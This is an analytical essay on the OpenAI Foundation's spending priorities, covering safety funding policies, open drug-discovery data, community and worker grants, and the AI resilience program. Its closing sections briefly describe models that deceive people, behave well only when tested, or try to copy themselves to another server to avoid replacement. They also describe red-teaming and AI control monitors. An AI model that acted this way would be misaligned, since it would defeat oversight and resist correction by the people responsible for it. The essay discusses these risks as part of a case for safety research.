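People who want the Foundation to prioritize safety could be asking for any of three policies. The Foundation could spend most of its money on safety, fund every good safety project before considering anything else, or reserve a minimum share for safety and divide the rest however it liked.

These policies can lead to very different budgets. Suppose the Foundation gives away $1 billion a year and sets its minimum share at 30 percent. The table compares a year in which good safety projects need $200 million with one in which they need $1.5 billion.

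| Policy | Safety budget if good projects need $200 million | Safety budget if good projects need $1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the money | More than $500 million, of which over $300 million goes to weak projects | More than $500 million |
| First claim | $200 million | The whole $1 billion |
| Minimum share of 30 percent | At least $300 million, of which at least $100 million goes to weak projects | At least $300 million |

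Giving safety first claim on the Foundation's money could be the most modest of the policies or the most extreme, depending on how many good safety projects need funding. It is also the policy the argument best supports. If safety is urgent and good projects lack money, the Foundation should fund those projects before others. But the premises don't imply that they will use up half the budget, and the argument gives no reason to fund bad ones. However, somebody has to decide which projects are good, and a board that set the standard high enough could give safety first claim and still spend almost nothing on it.

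A minimum share for AI safety makes sense for people who, like Whitmer, worry that the board will avoid research that is bad for business. It would not fully protect them, because the board could fill the quota with projects harmless to the business, especially if it counted everything it labels resilience. A useful minimum would have to apply to alignment research, independent testing and governance, and would work better if outsiders picked the grants.

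Giving safety most of the money also assumes that the field can use more than half of a very large budget well. Mowshowitz called health "highly off mission", which leans toward a majority share for safety because it rules out the main competitor for the money, but he did not propose a share. Leike and Whitmer did not propose one either, and both left room for other causes.

AI resilience accounts for about 16 percent of the sums the Foundation has announced for particular programs, so safety is not getting most of the money. Model safety is only one part of resilience, so it would also miss a minimum share of 30 percent, though it might meet one of 5 percent. It is harder to tell whether safety has had first claim on the money, because that depends on which good proposals the Foundation has turned down, and foundations seldom publish their rejections.

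## The case for health and science

Supporters of the health program point to the Foundation's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. If AGI arrived safely but cured no diseases and made nobody's life better, it would not have benefited humanity. If only rich people could afford what it discovered, it would not have benefited all of humanity. On this reading, the Foundation has to help deliver AGI's benefits as well as prevent its harms, and spending everything on safety would fulfill only part of its mission.

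In March 2026, Taylor called the mission "multi-faceted" and said he wanted the Foundation to "deliver real benefits in people's lives" as well as prepare for AI's challenges. He began with medicine because he thought AI could greatly speed up research there. Besides work on Alzheimer's and public data, he planned work on deadly diseases that get too little funding, starting with a workshop for AI researchers and disease experts.

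Trefethen, who runs the program, says it chose Alzheimer's because the problem is huge and growing as populations age, and because it suits AI. Death rates at any given age from heart disease, infections and some cancers have fallen in recent decades, but researchers have made little progress against Alzheimer's. They have tested more than 100 drugs in trials since 2000, and almost all failed. The disease seems to have many causes that interact over decades. Trefethen hopes AI can combine symptoms, blood markers and drug screens to work out how those causes interact.

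This reading can cover almost anything, so it gives a board very little guidance. In a discussion OpenAI held the week of the recapitalization, Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, hoped the Foundation would help bring AI to people everywhere, and added that they would also need clean water, electricity, food and roads (OpenAI, 2025). All of those would benefit humanity, so this reading would include them.

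The argument that health grants are part of the mission is easier to defend if it covers only grants that would make AGI more useful to people once it exists. An ordinary hospital ward would not qualify, but new measurements of how drugs behave in the body would, because even a very capable AI would need them. Most of the Foundation's science grants fit this narrower version reasonably well.

### Why medical data needs a charity

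Mahajan and Trefethen contrast biology with mathematics. AI has recently produced new results in mathematics, where researchers can often check a breakthrough without collecting data. Biologists can rarely work out by reasoning alone how fast the liver will break down a new molecule. They have to measure it, or measure enough similar molecules to predict it well.

Their example of what data can do is AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that laboratories had worked out by experiment. The system then showed its accuracy in CASP, a contest in which teams predict structures that the organizers have not yet released.

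Economists call an open dataset of this kind a public good, because one researcher can use it without leaving less for others and nobody has to pay for a copy. That makes it valuable to society but a poor investment for a company. Suppose a set of measurements would cost $10 million and save each of 50 drug companies $1 million. The companies would save $50 million in total, but one that paid the whole cost itself would lose $9 million. They could split the cost, but each would do better by letting the others pay and then downloading the results. One company could sell access instead, but that would shut out researchers who couldn't afford it.

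Mahajan and Trefethen conclude that some very useful datasets may never exist because "no individual institution has enough incentive or capacity to fund them." A charity doesn't need to earn its money back, so it can pay for the data and give it away.

The same reasoning applies to several of their other grants, including the one to CTD Commons for publishing the files of failed drugs. These files include correspondence with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator. A company that abandons a drug has little to gain from releasing them, but a rival could learn from them how to avoid the same mistake.

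The University of North Carolina (UNC) will collect data for personalized cancer vaccines. Researchers currently sequence a patient's tumor and predict which targets appear on the surface of its cells. The university will measure those targets directly in hundreds of tumors and record how strongly the patients' immune systems react to them. Its grant is $40 million, according to ABC7's *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research* (2026). That is nearly a third of the initial money for public data.

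Off-patent treatments have a similar problem. If a company paid for a successful large trial, competitors could sell the same product without having paid for the trial. Two such candidates for Alzheimer's are lithium orotate, which restored memory in mice with a version of the disease, and an older shingles vaccine.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer make a related argument about AI in hospitals. They regard the lack of accessible patient data as a major barrier to tools such as one that helps emergency room doctors recognize heart attacks. They co-founded a health data company, so they have a financial interest in that conclusion. The company is also a sign that private investors will pay to assemble some kinds of health data, though not necessarily to give it away.

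### What OpenADMET measures

ADMET stands for absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity. These properties determine whether a drug gets into the blood, where it goes, how the body breaks it down and removes it, and whether it does damage. OpenADMET studies them in small molecules, the type of drug found in most pills. Small molecules made up about three quarters of the drugs approved in the United States over the past decade.

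Chemists design a drug to act on a particular protein, called its target. In the body, the drug also encounters proteins that can break it down, pump it out of cells or cause side effects. *OpenADMET* (2025), the project's own paper, calls these proteins "anti-targets". For example, a cancer drug might block CDK2, a protein that helps cells divide. If the drug also blocks hERG, a channel in heart cells, it can cause serious heart problems. If it interferes with certain liver enzymes, it can change how the patient's other medicines work.

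Every team developing a small-molecule drug has to deal with roughly the same anti-targets. The paper estimates that 50 to 100 proteins come up frequently and that perhaps a few hundred cause most of the problems. That is few enough to study systematically, and because companies face the same proteins, one dataset could help many of them.

Researchers have some public data, but much of it is unreliable. A typical collection combines results from 20 to 50 papers that used different experimental methods. *OpenADMET* cites a comparison that found almost no correlation between different papers' measurements for the same compound and protein. Drug companies have their own data, but *OpenADMET* argues that even full access to it would not be enough, because researchers need results for a much wider range of molecules.

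The project therefore runs the same tests on large, varied sets of compounds. Its researchers train a model on the first results, then choose which molecules to make and test next based on where the model is least certain. They also test close relatives of molecules that bind to an anti-target, because a small chemical change can have a large effect that models struggle to predict. Images of the molecules attached to the proteins help explain these effects.

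Some of these tests are cheap. One, involving liver enzymes, costs less than $0.40 per compound. At that price, testing 30,000 compounds against 100 proteins would cost $1.2 million, not counting staff, the compounds themselves or harder tests such as the one for hERG.

OpenADMET also holds contests modeled on CASP. It keeps some measurements secret and invites outside teams to predict them. OpenADMET reports more than 370 participants and 4,000 submissions in a contest that used data from the drug company Expansion Therapeutics. So companies sometimes share data even when no charity pays them to collect it.

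### How much better data could help

Mahajan and Trefethen write that 90 percent of drug candidates fail in clinical trials, often because of problems with absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion or toxicity. The failure rate is well supported. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) reviewed six decades of evidence and found rates between about 80 and 91 percent. It attributed 77 percent of failures to biology, meaning the drug was unsafe, didn't work, or wasn't absorbed or processed properly by the body. Several of the researchers belong to groups that oppose animal experiments, which gives them a reason to emphasize failures that animal tests didn't predict.

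ADMET accounts for a smaller part of this than the Foundation's wording suggests. *Gaps and paths forward in cancer pharmacology and translational research* attributes 40 to 50 percent of failures to drugs that don't work, and ADMET data would do little to prevent most of those. Subtracting them from the 77 percent leaves 27 to 37 percent, close to the 30 percent that *OpenADMET* estimates. *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting* puts it at up to 50 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures.

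Suppose 100 drugs enter trials, 10 succeed and 27 fail because of ADMET problems. If perfect predictions let companies replace those 27 with drugs that had no such problems, and the replacements succeeded as often as the other 73, about four more would reach patients. That would be a big improvement across a whole industry, but most drugs would still fail.

OpenADMET had other funders before the OpenAI Foundation. OpenADMET (2025) lists the Gates Foundation, the software company Schrödinger, the Astera Institute and ARPA-H, a US government agency for health research. ARPA-H's *AVOID-OME* justifies the agency's award much as the Foundation justifies its own, as payment for an open resource that competing companies can all use. *The Open Molecular Software Foundation (OMSF)* puts the ARPA-H award at about $3.7 million. By July 2026, two months before the Foundation announced its grant, OpenADMET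 had made nearly 150,000 measurements on more than 30,000 compounds. Cambridge MedChem Consulting's *OpenADMET update* (2026) describes that as a more than tenfold increase in the publicly available data.

The British government gave £8 million to a similar project, OpenBind, which produces open data on how molecules bind to proteins, according to the University of Oxford's *OpenBind releases first open dataset and AI model for drug discovery* (2026). So other funders also pay for open drug data, though these two government awards are only a few million dollars or pounds each. The Foundation's grant to OpenADMET probably makes an existing project larger and faster, so the Foundation shouldn't get credit for everything the project produces.

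### Should medical research wait for stronger AI?

Mowshowitz's post calling the health program "off mission" also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where one reader defended the program and another challenged it. The defender thought that better health was one of the main ways AI would benefit humanity and that current systems were good enough to start. More than a million people die each week, the defender argued, so it makes no sense to postpone the search for a cure just because it will be easier later. That figure is about right for deaths from all causes, though medical research could prevent only some of them.

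The critic replied that AGI would do the same research much better and more cheaply. Until then, the critic argued, regulation was the main thing slowing medicine down, so dangerous AI would probably arrive before the grants helped many patients. The critic added that companies would pay for profitable medical uses of AI anyway, whereas few other funders were offering another $25 billion for AI safety. The defender agreed that regulation slowed medicine in many countries but thought that other countries could adopt new treatments quickly and that patients could travel there.

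The critic's point about profit is a good objection to some commercial research. If a laboratory uses AI to design a successful Alzheimer's drug, somebody can patent and sell it, so investors have a reason to pay for at least the later stages. The objection is weak against open datasets or trials of off-patent treatments, because whoever pays for them can't keep most of the gains.

Regulation is a problem for both. Filipova and colleagues cite an average of more than 13 years to develop a drug. At that pace, a company that began a project in 2027 using OpenADMET's data would start selling a medicine in about 2040. Better data can help the company choose a more promising molecule, but it can't shorten a two-year trial to two months. CTD Commons would help most with regulation because its files would show what the FDA objected to in earlier drugs. If AGI arrives within a few years, most of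 the benefit from these datasets would probably come afterward, and only if its arrival goes well.

Stronger AI would lower the cost of some parts of the research more than others. It could certainly make designing molecules and analyzing results cheaper, but so far, better models have not replaced measurements. *The Few-Shot Unreliability of Molecular Foundation Models*, by Wijaya and Babaei, tested three models already trained on large collections of molecules, giving them between 10 and 1,000 measurements of each of nine properties from OpenADMET. A much older method, which describes each molecule by the fragments it contains, made better predictions at every dataset size. A statistical adjustment helped the newer models. The result is only weak evidence about what AGI could do, because these were specialized chemistry models.

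AGI might also make the measurements cheaper, by choosing better experiments or running robotic laboratories around the clock. That weakens the case for paying now for quick tests like OpenADMET's, which a future AI system might repeat in a few weeks. It weakens the case much less for data that would take years to collect with any tools. Trefethen plans to help expand studies that follow people over time to see how Alzheimer's develops. If such a study needs ten years of observations, starting it three years later delays the answer by three years, no matter how capable the AI that analyzes the data is.

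The critic's argument about AGI is therefore a reason to favor slow data over fast data. Mahajan and Trefethen instead look for data that is "connected", meaning it follows biology across several steps, or "scarce", or "direct". Slow data will often be scarce, but a dataset can also be scarce because nobody has bothered to spend a month collecting it.

The critic's point about safety funding is harder to answer, because markets underfund alignment research for the same reason they underfund open medical data. Any company can use published data, or a published method for stopping models from deceiving people, without paying for it. The economic argument therefore supports both causes but doesn't establish which should come first. To decide that, the board would have to estimate how much good extra money would do in each.

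### Do the grants promote OpenAI's products?

OpenAI has a commercial interest in biology. In April 2026, the month the Foundation announced its Alzheimer's grants, the company launched a model for drug discovery and other life science research (Axios, *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*, 2026). Better public data could make such models more useful. Eloundou and Mishkin, two OpenAI researchers commenting on health data platforms, wrote that developing language models responsibly requires "high-quality and diverse datasets". Rivals can use the same data, but the companies with the most computing power may gain the most from it.

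Critics can also point to Achiam's remarks in October 2025. He said that OpenAI expected to build an AI researcher that would help find cures, and that this was part of the thinking behind the $25 billion pledge. A charity that paid to run such a system could send much of its health budget back to the company. The Foundation has less need to pay than most charities, because OpenAI Group must give it the models it reasonably needs for free. But a university with a Foundation grant could still spend part of the money on OpenAI's products.

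The grants announced so far look more like ordinary research funding. Gizmodo's *The OpenAI Foundation’s New Alzheimer’s Effort* emphasized that the money would pay human researchers and called the grants "a powerful and potentially huge gesture". Mowshowitz expected OpenAI to receive this kind of good publicity.

The OpenAI Foundation describes its community fund as "product-agnostic", but that description doesn't cover the health grants. The closest commitment for health is to make the data broadly accessible. That would protect well against favoritism if everyone got the data at the same time and on the same terms, but much less well if, say, OpenAI could train on the cancer data six months before anyone else. The Foundation could address most of these suspicions by publishing its grant agreements, including who sees the data first and whether grantees have to use a particular company's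 AI.

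## The case for communities, workers and wider access

Many of the nonprofits that tracked OpenAI's restructuring cared more about who would choose the Foundation's causes than about which causes they would choose. They argue that money dedicated to all of humanity already belongs to the public, so the public should share in it and have a say in how the Foundation spends it.

Part of this argument comes from a dispute in the 1990s over California's nonprofit health insurers, which could become for-profit companies only if they first preserved their charitable assets for the public. Those deals created the California Endowment and other large health foundations, each with a board separate from the company that had produced its wealth. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the deals established the principle that charitable assets belong to the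 public, not to founders or executives.

The other part is that AI companies train their models on text, images and recordings that millions of people produced, mostly without paying them. On this view, the public helped create OpenAI's fortune and should get some of it back. At a meeting in rural Northern California in 2025, someone asked whether a percentage of the money made from people's data could go to those people or to the nonprofit.

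Both arguments support a claim to benefit from the money, but they don't show that community groups should get it. If all of humanity owns the Foundation's wealth, a farmer in Malawi has as strong a claim as a renter in Los Angeles. So do people not yet born, who would lose the most in a catastrophe. A right to benefit also doesn't imply a right to decide. A children's hospital can serve its patients well without letting them vote on its budget. Anyone who wants the public to have a say in the spending needs a further reason. They could argue that people know their own needs better than a board does, or that nobody should make decisions for humanity without asking it.

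### The Nonprofit Commission

In April 2025, OpenAI appointed a commission to advise it on what the nonprofit should do. Daniel Zingale, a former adviser to two California governors, led it. The other members were Dolores Huerta, who co-founded the United Farm Workers union; Monica Lozano, a former newspaper executive; Robert Ross, who had run the California Endowment; and Jack Oliver, a lawyer and private equity partner.

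The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025) published its report on 16 July, after consulting more than 500 people and 100 organizations over three months. It held seven listening sessions, invited written submissions and interviewed senior OpenAI researchers. The organizations "represent over 7 million Americans", which presumably counts their members and clients rather than the people consulted. The organizations included a Teamsters local, food banks, a Spanish-language radio network and the Episcopal Diocese of Los Angeles. A few groups that work on advanced AI also took part, including the Alignment Research Center and the AI Futures Project.

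The commissioners wanted the nonprofit to support what they called the "People Sector", meaning unions, congregations, arts groups and other local organizations. Their ten recommendations to OpenAI's board called for an emergency fund for community groups that had lost their donors, public education about AI, long-term grants with few conditions, and better schools, housing and health care. They also asked for a more independent board and for formal ways to show how public comments had changed its decisions. They proposed no budget and did not say which recommendation should come first if money ran short.

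AI safety is seventh on a separate list of ten strategic priorities. Under that heading, the commissioners wrote that the nonprofit should fund independent safety research and "adversarial testing by trusted actors", in which outsiders try to make a system misbehave. Their example was a center where technology ethicists, unions and human rights groups would test AI systems together. It might catch a hiring tool that discriminates against older applicants, but it would be poorly equipped to detect hidden goals in a very capable model.

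The list of priorities isn't clearly a ranking, so safety's seventh place means little by itself. The ten recommendations to the board are stronger evidence, because none is devoted to safety. The recommendation on investment names several of the priorities, including local organizing, worker power and public literacy, but not safety. The commissioners did ask for an "unwavering commitment to safety and accountability" in their covering letter. They seem to have thought of safety mostly as a duty governing OpenAI's conduct, and of grants mostly as a way to help communities.

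### What the coalition asked for

Eyes on OpenAI, the coalition of mostly Californian nonprofits, began organizing before the Commission existed. In January 2025 its members urged California's attorney general to investigate the restructuring. They wanted to know how OpenAI would value the charity's assets and wanted assurance that the nonprofit would be independent of the business. Since the recapitalization, the coalition has pressed the Foundation to diversify its investments, and one member, the organizing network PICO California, has said it will keep urging the Foundation to give more.

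All these demands are about who controls the money and how much of it there is. A Foundation with an independent board and a diversified portfolio could meet them while spending most of its budget on alignment research. That would surely disappoint some members, but their argument about public ownership wouldn't rule it out.

The first community grants did little to satisfy critics. Don Howard, who runs California's James Irvine Foundation, called the initial $40.5 million, about 0.03 percent of the OpenAI Foundation's assets as then valued, "an embarrassingly small amount of money". Catherine Bracy of the nonprofit TechEquity thought a larger budget wouldn't help, because the OpenAI Foundation would still be "a glorified corporate social responsibility program". Her objection applies equally to safety grants, since the same board would approve them.

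### Why fund local groups?

The OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* (2026) credits the Commission with the idea for the People-First AI Fund. OpenAI's *Supporting nonprofit and community innovation* (2025) also cites the Commission's input, and OpenAI announced the fund the same month the Commission reported. The fund is narrower than the emergency fund the Commission proposed, because it seeks nonprofits interested in using or understanding AI, not simply those short of money.

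The fund is based on the idea that people already take their problems to local organizations they trust. Somebody facing eviction is more likely to visit a legal aid office than to ask an AI company for help. If the office learns to use AI well, its clients can benefit without using a chatbot themselves. The OpenAI Foundation attaches few conditions to the grants because it believes grantees understand their work better than it does.

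One grantee, the Rural Opportunity Institute in North Carolina, helps rural schools claim public money for students' mental health care. It used AI for back-office work while helping its partner schools double their revenue from Medicaid, the public health insurance program for poorer Americans. The number of students receiving care tripled. These results came before the new grant, so they are evidence of what such a group can do, but not of what the fund has achieved. They also don't show how much AI contributed.

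Makanju argues more broadly that organizations providing local services have usually been among the last to benefit from new technology, and she doesn't want that to happen again with AI. Her best evidence is the treatment of hepatitis C. Doctors have had a highly effective cure for more than a decade, yet two-thirds of Americans with the disease remain untreated. Some patients go undiagnosed, while others can't get the drug or drop out of care. If AGI invented a hundred such cures, many people could miss out on them for the same reasons.

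That is a good argument for improving delivery, and it fits the Foundation's purpose better than a general appeal to community. But it supports some of the fund's grants much better than others. For example, the Nashville Jazz Workshop plans to make its concert archive searchable, which sounds like a pleasant use of AI but has little to do with whether AGI benefits humanity.

### Workers

Most adults depend on their own wages or those of someone in their household. If AGI could do most jobs better and more cheaply, many people might lose their main source of income, while the gains would go first to whoever owned the AI systems. So AGI could fail to benefit all of humanity by causing mass unemployment, even if the systems were aligned and did exactly what their owners intended.

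Taylor announced that the Foundation had begun talking to unions, small business owners and economists about practical responses. The jobs program plans to test, among other ideas, a public wealth fund, in which a government would own shares and pay residents from the returns. An American fund that held $1 trillion and paid out 4 percent a year would give each of the country's roughly 340 million people about $118 a year.

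The Foundation could afford a trial of a fund that replaces lost wages, though no charity could pay for one across a whole country. The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit suggested paying an "AI dividend" in a rural or tribal area where automation had displaced workers. Giving $1,000 a year to each of 10,000 people would cost $10 million a year, or 4 percent of the Foundation's initial commitment to the jobs program. A trial could show whether the money kept people in their homes or helped them retrain, but not what would happen to prices and wages if every town lost its jobs at once, which is the case that matters most if AGI arrives.

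Other money is available to study the problem. Chalfant (2026), in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, reports that OpenAI itself made grants to groups including the American Enterprise Institute and the Progressive Policy Institute to study AI's economic and social effects. Governments also have a strong political reason to act once voters start losing jobs, though they may act late. The Foundation would probably add most by testing policies before there is a crisis.

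### Voice technology and weather forecasts

In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation joined 59 other organizations in a five-year effort to widen access to AI outside the United States. The effort aims to let an estimated 3.4 billion more people use AI in their own language and voice. According to the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026), only a small share of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have enough data to support strong AI systems. Voice matters because many people find typing difficult or can't read well.

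*Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (Pollard, 2026) gives the example of a pregnant woman in Malawi who says that her water has broken. A model could translate her words as "thrown away water", and a health worker relying on that translation might not realize that she is about to give birth.

The coalition plans to collect speech and text with people's consent and publish much of it under open licenses. Like open medical data, these collections would help every developer, so each has a reason to let others pay, though companies already fund some of this work. Google has been funding the collection of more than 150,000 hours of speech across India. Anthropic, another signatory, admits that its products lag in many African languages. With 60 organizations involved, the OpenAI Foundation can claim only part of the credit for what they achieve.

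Mark Suzman, who runs the Gates Foundation, told Pollard that he would want to build these datasets "even if AI was frozen right now". Widening access therefore conflicts less with safety than it might seem, because someone who wants companies to stop training more powerful models can still want a farmer in Malawi to be able to make good use of the existing ones.

The $60 million forecasting project aims to reach 100 million small farmers in South and Southeast Asia and East Africa within three years. A false start to the monsoon can lead a farmer to plant early and then lose the crop in a dry spell. Traditional forecasting models need supercomputers that many poorer countries can't afford. AI models can now match or beat the traditional models with far less computing power, and researchers can tune them to predict what farmers most need to know, such as when the rains will be steady enough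 for planting. Partner organizations will send the forecasts by text message, voice and chatbot. The OpenAI Foundation hopes that governments and development banks will eventually take over the cost.

If the project reaches its target, it will cost the Foundation about 60 cents per farmer. The University of Chicago's Innovation Commission reports that farmers in several randomized trials changed their plans in response to accurate forecasts and gained up to $141 each. Even if only one farmer in 100 gained that much and the rest nothing, the average benefit would be $1.41, more than twice the Foundation's cost. This estimate is rough, because governments and other partners will also pay and $141 is the top of the range. The university also receives money from the project. Still, the evidence for forecasts is better than the evidence for most of the Foundation's community grants.

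These forecasts don't require AGI, and the project would be worthwhile even if nobody ever built AGI, so a skeptic could call the project ordinary development aid. The language data has a clearer link to the mission, because more capable future systems will also need to understand what people say to them.

### Was the Commission pandering?

The harshest criticism of the Commission came before it had reported, from a former OpenAI employee whom the journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed in April 2025 for his newsletter, Obsolete. OpenAI had announced that it would consult leaders in health, science, education and public services, particularly in California. The former employee called this "pandering" and said it felt like a bribe to the state's nonprofits, which might otherwise oppose the restructuring. The employee argued that most nonprofits didn't care about AI safety and that California's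 attorney general presumably knew nothing about it, so OpenAI could win them over with money for science and education while abandoning its real mission.

Orson Aguilar, a leader of Eyes on OpenAI, also thought "pandering" was the right word, but for a different reason. He thought the Commission distracted people from asking whether the nonprofit was independent and what its assets were worth.

The timing supports their suspicion. OpenAI needed the attorney general not to block its plan when it chose advisers with strong connections in California and, as Lovely noted, no clear experience in AI governance. But the claim that nobody in California cared about safety was partly a guess, and the attorney general's October 2025 agreement with OpenAI, which included specific protections for safety decisions, counts against it. The money also did not silence every group that took it. PICO California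 accepted $450,000 and stayed in the coalition, and its director said the grant carried no special limits on advocacy.

The consultation may have been worthwhile whatever OpenAI's motives were. A few directors, most of whom also sit on the company's board, control a fortune meant to benefit everyone. They don't answer to voters or to customers who could take their money elsewhere. Asking people what they need can correct some of the directors' mistakes, and it gives people who disagree with a decision more reason to accept it. A foundation that the public distrusts will also find it harder to defend safety research that slows down a popular product.

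Consultation gives that kind of legitimacy only if it can change the outcome, and the record here is mixed. The Commission suggested tools to help tenants foresee an eviction and find legal aid, and the second round of community grants included JustFix, a New York group exploring AI tools for renters facing eviction. But the hepatitis C program, which is twice the size of that entire round, probably began inside OpenAI. The Commission's report mentions that OpenAI staff were already working on hepatitis C care with a health system. The Commission also gave only nonbinding advice and then disbanded, so it has no role in dividing the $25 billion.

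OpenAI also damaged its own case. During its lawsuit with Elon Musk, it subpoenaed several nonprofit critics, including the San Francisco Foundation, for their internal communications. Ross, one of the commissioners, called the subpoenas "distressing". Groups are unlikely to give a funder honest advice if they expect a subpoena for criticizing it.

### All of humanity, or mostly Americans?

The Commission acknowledged that AI affects the whole world but said it had begun where its roots were deepest. The grants also favor the United States. The $200 million announced for the community fund and the hepatitis C program all pays for work there. Adding the $60 million for farmers brings the total to $260 million, of which 77 percent goes to Americans, who make up about 4 percent of the world's population. The voice project might reduce that share somewhat.

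An American charity with a small staff has practical reasons to start at home. It can check a legal aid office in Bakersfield more easily than one in Dhaka, and a new program may need to learn from its mistakes nearby before it expands. These are good reasons for the first year or two, but they become weaker as the Foundation grows, especially since it has already found partners who can work with farmers on two continents.

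A board that took "all of humanity" literally would favor work that people anywhere can use, such as speech data for neglected languages. Alignment research would also meet that standard, because a method for keeping AI systems under control would protect people in countries where the Foundation makes no grants. Safety advocates can therefore accept much of the argument about fairness and still reject most of the community grants.

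## AI resilience, the Foundation's broader idea of safety

The OpenAI Foundation's position lies between putting safety first and sharing out AI's benefits. It funds medicine and community groups, and it also runs a program against AI's dangers that it calls AI resilience. The program includes alignment research as well as early warning of pandemics, secure software and studies of how chatbots affect teenagers.

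Wojciech Zaremba explained the reasoning in June 2026, three months after he left research at OpenAI to run the program. *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (Heath, 2026) reports that he was using a memoir about the eradication of smallpox as a guide.

### Fire, electricity and alignment

Zaremba compares AI to fire and electricity. Fire kept people warm but also burned down cities, so people developed fire-resistant materials, hydrants, fire departments and building codes. Edison's Pearl Street power station began lighting Manhattan in 1882, and electrical fires and electrocutions followed. Electricity became safe once engineers added insulation and circuit breakers, independent laboratories tested products, and industry adopted a National Electrical Code. Zaremba thinks AI needs similar protections much sooner, because it is changing within years, while resilience to fire took millennia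 and resilience to electricity took decades.

He writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome for society depended mainly on solving alignment. He still calls alignment critical and "central to our work", but now considers it "only one part of the puzzle".

There is a good argument for that view. An aligned model does what people intend, and some people intend harm. If a terrorist asks for help making a virus, a model that reliably carries out the request is more dangerous than one that gets it wrong. OpenAI can train its models to refuse such requests, but it can't make every other developer do the same. And as Zaremba told Heath, even the safest models wouldn't "solve the problem of jobs".

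In the same interview he also said that "there is no way to align fire," that the same was true of electricity, and that "we need to be resilient to the outcomes." Heath took this to mean that OpenAI was comfortable presenting AI's progress as inevitable.

The comparison works badly for alignment. Insulation and circuit breakers make electrical equipment itself safer, so they resemble alignment more than they resemble a fire department. A misaligned AI system might also get around safety measures in ways fire can't, such as by behaving well when it detects that it is being tested. And people learned much of what they know about fire safety from fires, which wouldn't work for AI if the first disaster killed most of the people who would have learned from it.

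The essay is more careful than the interview, because it makes the safety of models one of the program's four areas.

### Biosecurity

AI that speeds up biological research could also help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Zaremba wants to fund prevention, detection and defense, and he prefers measures that work against any pathogen, since nobody knows which one an attacker would choose. Prevention means making the necessary expertise, equipment and materials harder to get. For example, a company that makes DNA to order could check what a sequence does before shipping it. If an attacker succeeds, early detection gives time to act, and protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and medicines reduce the number of people who fall ill.

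The OpenAI Foundation gave $17.2 million to SecureBio, a nonprofit that looks for new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs. SecureBio's *Building a three-day early warning* explains that most detection systems search for a list of known threats, which an engineered virus might not match. SecureBio instead sequences the genetic material of everything in a sample and looks for signs of trouble, including signs of engineering.

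The process now takes 14 days from sample collection to a usable result, and SecureBio aims to cut that to three within a year. If infections doubled every three days, an alarm 11 days earlier would come when only about one-thirteenth as many people had caught the virus. That helps only if officials believe the alarm and respond. SecureBio also says a system that could protect a whole country would cost much more, so the grant mainly pays to show that fast detection is possible.

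The grant creates a conflict of interest, because SecureBio also tests AI models, including OpenAI's, for biological risks. The money can pay only for detection. SecureBio says its testing team has separate leadership and budgets, and the grant doesn't restrict what anyone there can publish. These precautions are sensible, but the testers might still go easier on OpenAI if they knew their colleagues hoped for another grant, so it would help if other groups repeated some of their tests.

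Scharfman and Strahle (2026) argue in *Biosecurity Strategy* that AI helps attackers much more than defenders, because physical defenses can't improve as fast as computing. A laboratory can switch to a better AI model in an afternoon, but fitting air filters in a city's schools might take years. If they are right, the Foundation should start paying for physical defenses that are slow to build before it knows how serious the threat will be.

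### Cybersecurity

Taylor did not list cybersecurity when he described the program in March, but Zaremba included it in June. AI models that write good code can also find flaws in other people's code, which lets attackers work faster and with less skill. Big companies can afford to defend themselves, so Zaremba wants to help important organizations that can't, and a small water utility would be an obvious candidate.

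The Foundation also has a more ambitious plan to remove software flaws before anyone can exploit them. It is advertising for a *Program Director, Formal Methods* to lead this work. With formal methods, a programmer states exactly what a piece of software must never do, such as read memory that belongs to another program. A mathematical proof then shows that no input can make the code do it. Ordinary testing tries only some of the possible inputs and may miss the one an attacker finds. If AI systems can write these proofs cheaply and a simpler program can check them, defenders could eliminate whole types of flaw without trusting the AI.

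A proof covers only what the programmer thought to specify. It can't stop a hospital clerk from giving a password to a caller pretending to be from the IT department. The Foundation seems aware of these limits, since it wants a director who won't oversell "what the technology can guarantee".

The Foundation's cybersecurity plan partly overlaps with the company's work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that OpenAI will give operators of essential services AI tools, training and technical help. The US$1 billion commitment is more than seven times the figure Zaremba gave for the first grants in all four areas. The Foundation would probably add more by funding formal methods than by funding similar help for the same operators.

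### Young people

Children and teenagers often take up new technology first, and researchers don't yet know much about how AI affects their learning, friendships and development. Zaremba plans to start with independent research, which would inform safety standards for products and help schools and parents decide how to use those products.

That reduces harm only if researchers find a problem and somebody acts on it. Suppose a study found that lonely teenagers saw their friends less after a chatbot began messaging them unprompted. A company could turn that feature off for minors, or a standard could require every company to do so. The evidence might come too late for the teenagers in the study, but it could help other teenagers later.

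The company also funds this area on a small scale. It pledged $2 million to a research network whose teams control their own conclusions, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026).

### Model safety

Model safety addresses the danger that safety advocates worry about most. Zaremba describes models that "break out", deceive people or pursue goals beyond their design, and he expects the problem to matter more as AI approaches and passes human intelligence. He wants to fund independent institutions that evaluate models, public infrastructure to check that companies deploy them safely, and alignment research that the whole field can use.

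OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* defines AI model safety as technical work on understanding and improving how models behave. That includes red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave; interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model; and AI control, which tries to limit the damage a model could do even if it were misaligned. For example, a second model might check every command before the first one can run it.

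Testing reduces harm only if it changes what a company does. Suppose an outside laboratory finds that a new model behaves well until it learns that its operators plan to replace it, and then tries to copy itself to another server. The company could retrain the model, cut off its network access or delay the release, but it could also ignore the finding. The program therefore also plans to fund stronger industry standards, which would make it easier for customers and regulators to object if the company released the model anyway.

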